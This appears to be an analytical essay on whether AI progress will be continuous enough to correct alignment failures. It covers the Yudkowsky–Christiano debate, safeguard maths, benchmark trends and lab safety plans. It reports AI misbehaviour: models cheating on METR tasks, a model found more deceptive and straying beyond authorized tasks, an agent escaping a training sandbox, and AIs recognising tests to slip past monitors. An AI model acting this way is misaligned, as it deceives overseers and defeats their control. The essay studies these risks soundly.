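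In the discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter explained why practice might be unusually hard to arrange. Car makers can learn from crash tests because the cars they sell are nearly identical to the ones they crash. Satellite builders can put components in a vacuum chamber, but they can't remove gravity or easily reproduce years of radiation, and many satellites fail. AI adds another problem, because a sufficiently capable system will know whether it has a real opportunity to take over. The commenter compared it to a satellite with a "Test mode" and a "Launch mode" that run substantially different software, and a law that allows engineers to test it only in the first and launch it only in the second.

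Developers could try to build honeypots, fake opportunities realistic enough to fool the AI. The commenter doubted that honeypots could fool a superintelligence. Shlegeris answered that developers could use them on weaker AIs to improve their alignment methods. He agreed that an AI's good behaviour while it lacks power is poor evidence of how it will behave once it has some, but only if the AI is working against its developers. He wanted to make sure beforehand that it isn't, so that its gaining power would be less frightening.

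### Yudkowsky's numbers

Yudkowsky used a numerical example to argue that even careful developers would fail. In his example, 24 things change between the AIs whose failures people can observe and the AIs whose failures kill them. Observers see early signs of 12 changes, anticipate another 6 and deliberately produce them in experiments, and miss the last 6. Those 6 changes cause a third of the safety measures developed beforehand to fail, which he concludes is enough to kill people.

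Shlegeris doubted that so much would change, since machine learning does not normally produce many large discontinuities. Asked for examples, Yudkowsky named AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, then smarter than humanity, and frontier models written by the previous generation of frontier models. Another commenter accepted the figures but not the conclusion, giving the example of safety monitors that watch for dangerous thoughts. If people shut the AI down when any monitor raises an alarm, one working monitor is enough to keep them safe.

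The chance of survival depends heavily on whether people need every safeguard to hold or only one. Suppose there are six safeguards that fail independently, each with a 2/3 chance of holding. If people need all six, the chance of survival is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. If one is enough, it is 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9%.

| How the safeguards work | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Independent, all six must hold | 9% |
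| Independent, any four must hold | 68% |
| Independent, one is enough | 99.9% |
| All hold or fail together | 67% |

This calculation does not include the speed of AI progress. The result depends on how many safeguards people can do without and on whether the same cause would defeat them all. A slower takeoff helps if people use the time to add safeguards that fail for different reasons, but adding more of the same kind does little. Under the test-mode argument, one such common cause may be an AI's ability to recognize a real opportunity, which could get it past every safeguard that depends on catching it in a test.

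Yudkowsky set out the argument at greatest length in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. His first example is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA's engineers had designed to accept software updates from Earth so that they could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to fix the mistake.

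The essay also argues that gradual progress does not guarantee time to correct mistakes. France spent years building the Maginot Line on the lessons of the First World War, and Germany came through the Ardennes forest instead. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing after another, but France did not have time to watch the first battalion, work out what was wrong and rebuild its defences before the next arrived. Yudkowsky adds that even when nobody gets smarter, lending a person ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can tell when stealing is worthwhile.

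These examples show that a continuous process can still end in an irreversible defeat. They don't show how often that happens, and several readers of the essay thought the real disagreement was quantitative. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, accepted that there will be critical tries but expected preparatory work with weaker AIs to make catastrophe substantially less likely. How much less would depend on the time available, how well people use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied that such work teaches something, only that it will teach enough.

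### The book and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several reviewers thought it depended on a leap that the book never justified. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects these objections ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement). It quotes Alexander, who thought Yudkowsky and Soares imagined a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous before anyone notices. He didn't understand why they believed this, and could only refer his readers to the essay on the sharp left turn. A Lawfare review called the book's thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled what would happen before the first superhuman AI.

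Clara Collier made the most detailed version of the complaint in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. The book she reviewed warns that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argued that this assumes current AIs differ so much from a superintelligence that we can learn nothing from studying them. She thought people would have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed.

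Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He wrote that current alignment work is relevant but insufficient. Suppose astronomers discover a killer asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers' knowledge of spacecraft would be relevant, but they couldn't learn from a failed attempt, because it would kill everyone. Developers might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed. Harms added that the book's takeover story deliberately leaves out an intelligence explosion until after the AI controls the planet.

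In her reply, Collier withdrew the claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion but still argued that it needs some radical discontinuity. In the book's takeover story, a company lets an AI called Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and Collier read this as Sable suddenly gaining a new ability and desire to escape. Another reader objected that Sable has only stronger versions of tendencies that current models already show. Collier responded by asking why, in that case, studying current models would tell us nothing useful about containing Sable.

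She also questioned whether any single level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over the world. Designing a biological weapon, for example, may require many slow laboratory experiments however clever the designer is. AIs might outperform human experts across a wide range of capability levels without being able to seize control. The outcome would then depend on how people and other AIs responded. This makes the critical threshold harder to locate but does not remove it. Her objection to the book's certainty is stronger. Harms's asteroid example shows that people could fail despite relevant experience, but the book sets out to show that they will. She would have accepted the claim that the chance of death is unacceptably high.

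### AI that helps to align its successors

The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. In a passage reproduced in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he wrote that this period might last only months or years but that he saw no good argument for a highly discontinuous jump. In his view, humans would first align an AI slightly below human level, then humans and that AI would align the next one, and so on, so humans would not have to align a superintelligence by themselves. At each step, the helpers would be nearly as capable as the system they were aligning.

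Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, estimated how much this might help. He imagined a company whose AIs outperform the best human researchers, genuinely try to do good work, and supply three million years of labour per calendar year at 50 times human speed, which takes 60,000 copies. If a fifth of them work on alignment, each of those 12,000 copies does more than eight years' work in two months and 25 years' work in six. Greenblatt thought such a company would probably be fine even if it put the other four-fifths into making AI more capable.

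The calculation starts from AIs that are already well aligned, and a participant on MIRI's side objected that this assumes much of what Greenblatt needed to show. Greenblatt accepted that the starting point was uncertain and estimated a chance of about 40% that AIs at this level would be scheming by default. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he wrote that most of the problem lies in handing the work over to AIs that will do it well. On that view, the decisive step comes earlier, with systems that people have a better chance of understanding. If the first AI helpers are secretly working against their developers, the rest of MacAskill's chain makes matters worse.

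MacAskill also assumes that each generation of AI resembles the last. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that future AI will be of a different type from today's language models, and that it will pursue its goals ruthlessly unless there is a conceptual breakthrough. In 2019 much of the attention in AI went to systems like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered games by trial and error. Attention later shifted to language models. Byrnes recalls Greenblatt describing this shift as continuous, since both are forms of machine learning. This baffled Byrnes, who thinks the two kinds of system pose wildly different alignment problems.

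Greenblatt objected to the paraphrase but agreed that progress can be continuous while the systems still "differ substantially in some important respects". Capabilities might therefore rise smoothly even as a change of method makes the previous generation's safety work much less useful. But Greenblatt expected many or most of the techniques he studies to work on advanced AI of either kind.

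## What AI progress and alignment tests have shown, 2022–2026

In 2022, the year of Soares's essay, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among them. Models did no better than chance on such tasks until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply. If new abilities appear this way, developers cannot predict them by testing smaller models.

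### Jumps that come from the scoring

A year later Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Many benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect mathematically. Suppose a model's underlying score *z* rises smoothly with its scale *s*, as in *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the benchmark records a pass only when *z* exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded result then jumps from 0 to 1 when *z* crosses τ.

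Long tasks have a similar effect. The figures below are for a 20-step task in which mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the result.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, the chance of completing the whole task rises about thirtyfold. The jump appears because the task is scored only as a whole, but the new ability is real, since the model used to fail almost every time and now succeeds about one time in three. An AI's attempt to take over would also be a long task that succeeds or fails as a whole, so the danger could rise abruptly while the underlying skills improve smoothly. Developers could anticipate this only if they knew which steps mattered and could measure them.

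Later work suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using continuous measures such as the probability a model gave to the right answer. Those scores improved only after the model's pretraining loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. Schaeffer and his colleagues had acknowledged that some jumps might be genuine.

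*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a middle view. When researchers repeated the same training with different random starting points, some series of models improved suddenly at a skill as model size increased, while others improved steadily. The probability of learning the skill can change smoothly with scale even though a particular model either learns it or doesn't. Because repeating full-scale training costs too much, the experiments used toy models and partly retrained language models, and a developer usually sees only one result at each scale. If a dangerous skill had a 10% chance of appearing in this year's model and a 60% chance in next year's, the developer would probably not see it this year and would have little reason to expect it next year.

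### How fast AI has improved

The main measures of frontier AI show rapid and accelerating progress, with few signs of a break in the trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, tracks the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR (2026) found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but about every 131 days since 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape Christiano had used. METR had also seen no sign of a slowdown.

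By mid-2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's time-horizon test could measure. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks, so its result depended on how METR treated those attempts. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. With so few long tasks, METR would struggle to tell a sudden jump from a continuation of the trend.

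The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen steadily since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

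Although a steeper slope is not itself a discontinuity, the individual scores show two larger steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 in June 2024. The first reasoning models raised it to 136.6 in September and 142.7 in December, and each step equalled about a year's progress at the non-reasoning rate. No later record up to June 2026 beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points. The two steps are far smaller than the discontinuities AI Impacts calls "large", which each covered at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. Their size is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's range for the September score runs from about 133 to 138. Epoch AI cautions that its method looks for a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration may be more continuous.

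Results on a single benchmark can look much more dramatic. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI works out unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve all the environments and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

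This is extremely fast, but the two figures alone don't show a discontinuity. If the odds of success had multiplied by about 3.9 every two months, the score would have risen from 1% in March to 4% in May, 13% in July, 38% in September and 70% in November. Someone who checked only in March and November would see a sudden jump, even though the odds had grown at a constant rate.

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. It tests an ability Byrnes stressed in 2025, knowing which experiment to run and how to interpret the result. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three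 months since December 2025. Eight tasks are a small sample of research, and less than a year is a short time from which to project a trend.

Even smooth progress at these speeds leaves developers little time to correct problems. The table shows how much each measure would grow while they worked on a fix.

| Measure and doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, whole record (196 days) | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
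| METR, since 2023 (131 days) | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| *TasteVal* (three months) | 4 times | 16 times |

In the last case, the measure would quadruple while developers spent six months on a fix. An AI that can handle tasks four times as long is not necessarily four times as dangerous, and AI may speed up work on the fix, as Christiano expected. But developers would have tested the fix on a much weaker system than the one that needed it.

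### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold.

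Both men had thought the result unlikely, but Yudkowsky's forecast was better because he had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had found their views equally plausible should therefore now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that losing the bet might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

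The forecasts were about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winning earlier than forecast does not imply a sudden jump in ability. DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point in 2024, though they took up to three days on some problems. This looks more like fast, continuous progress than a jump with no intermediate systems. The result also doesn't show whether alignment would keep up.

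### How the laboratories rely on continuity

Several leading developers' safety plans assume that AI progress will be gradual. Rohin Shah, who had argued that AI has no critical threshold, led the work on Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump far if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This would let DeepMind test its safety methods on each generation of models and discover which ones stop working. The assumption still allows a fast takeoff, because the inputs will grow quickly if AI systems multiply the research effort.

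In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, so it made sense to treat weak systems such as GPT-2 with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

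Anthropic's safety case in its *Risk Report* (2026) also rests partly on the claim that experience with its earlier, weaker models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. The company lists as a limitation of this argument that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". The capability trends give some support to the assumption that capabilities won't change suddenly. They give much less support to the same assumption about propensities, because a model's aims could change without affecting its benchmark scores.

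In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits in advance. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models be compared by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, calculated as the exponential of the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, predicting the next piece of text is as uncertain for the model as a choice among four equally likely options. Pachocki wanted developers to stop at agreed levels until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

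A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

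OpenAI's figures show that perplexity is an incomplete guide to capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Yet models became far more capable during the flat period. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

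Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

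Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers would therefore have little basis for choosing the level at which to stop.

A limit on pre-training perplexity could also cause a jump in capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, argue that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped them from using these methods fully. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, capabilities could catch up very quickly. Larsen et al. still favoured the proposal, because a delay provides more time even if faster progress follows, and the surge might never come if developers relaxed the limit gradually. They would have preferred to restrict the search for new methods too.

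### Finding failures and fixing them

OpenAI has at least once done what Christiano's argument requires of developers. In September 2026 it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). According to The Wall Street Journal, the tests found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to Constantin, OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox.

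These decisions show that tests can reveal alignment failures before release and that a company will sometimes make sacrifices to act on them, but not that the next model was free of such failures. Suppose that each time a developer trains a model, there is a 20% chance that it misbehaves openly in tests, a 5% chance that it hides its misbehaviour and a 75% chance that it is well aligned. If the developer rejects every model that fails and trains another, it will never release one that misbehaves openly in tests, but just over 6% of the models it releases will be hiding their misbehaviour, however many times it repeats the same test.

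The test results may also mislead. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she found it hard to tell whether training had simply taught the models to game the tests. The same month, Pachocki wrote in an essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (covered in The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

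METR's review of Anthropic's risk report bears more directly on systems able to take over. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

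A good safety record cannot settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky if it depends on the models' limited capabilities. To settle it, researchers would need evidence that safeguards or alignment training would still work on a much more capable model, and METR did not find enough such evidence.

Limited capabilities may also be providing less protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Globaia, summarizing a companion assessment, reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of still faster acceleration significant. Outsiders can check little of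 this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If that continues, developers could learn less from each generation of models, even if gradual progress gives them many generations to study.
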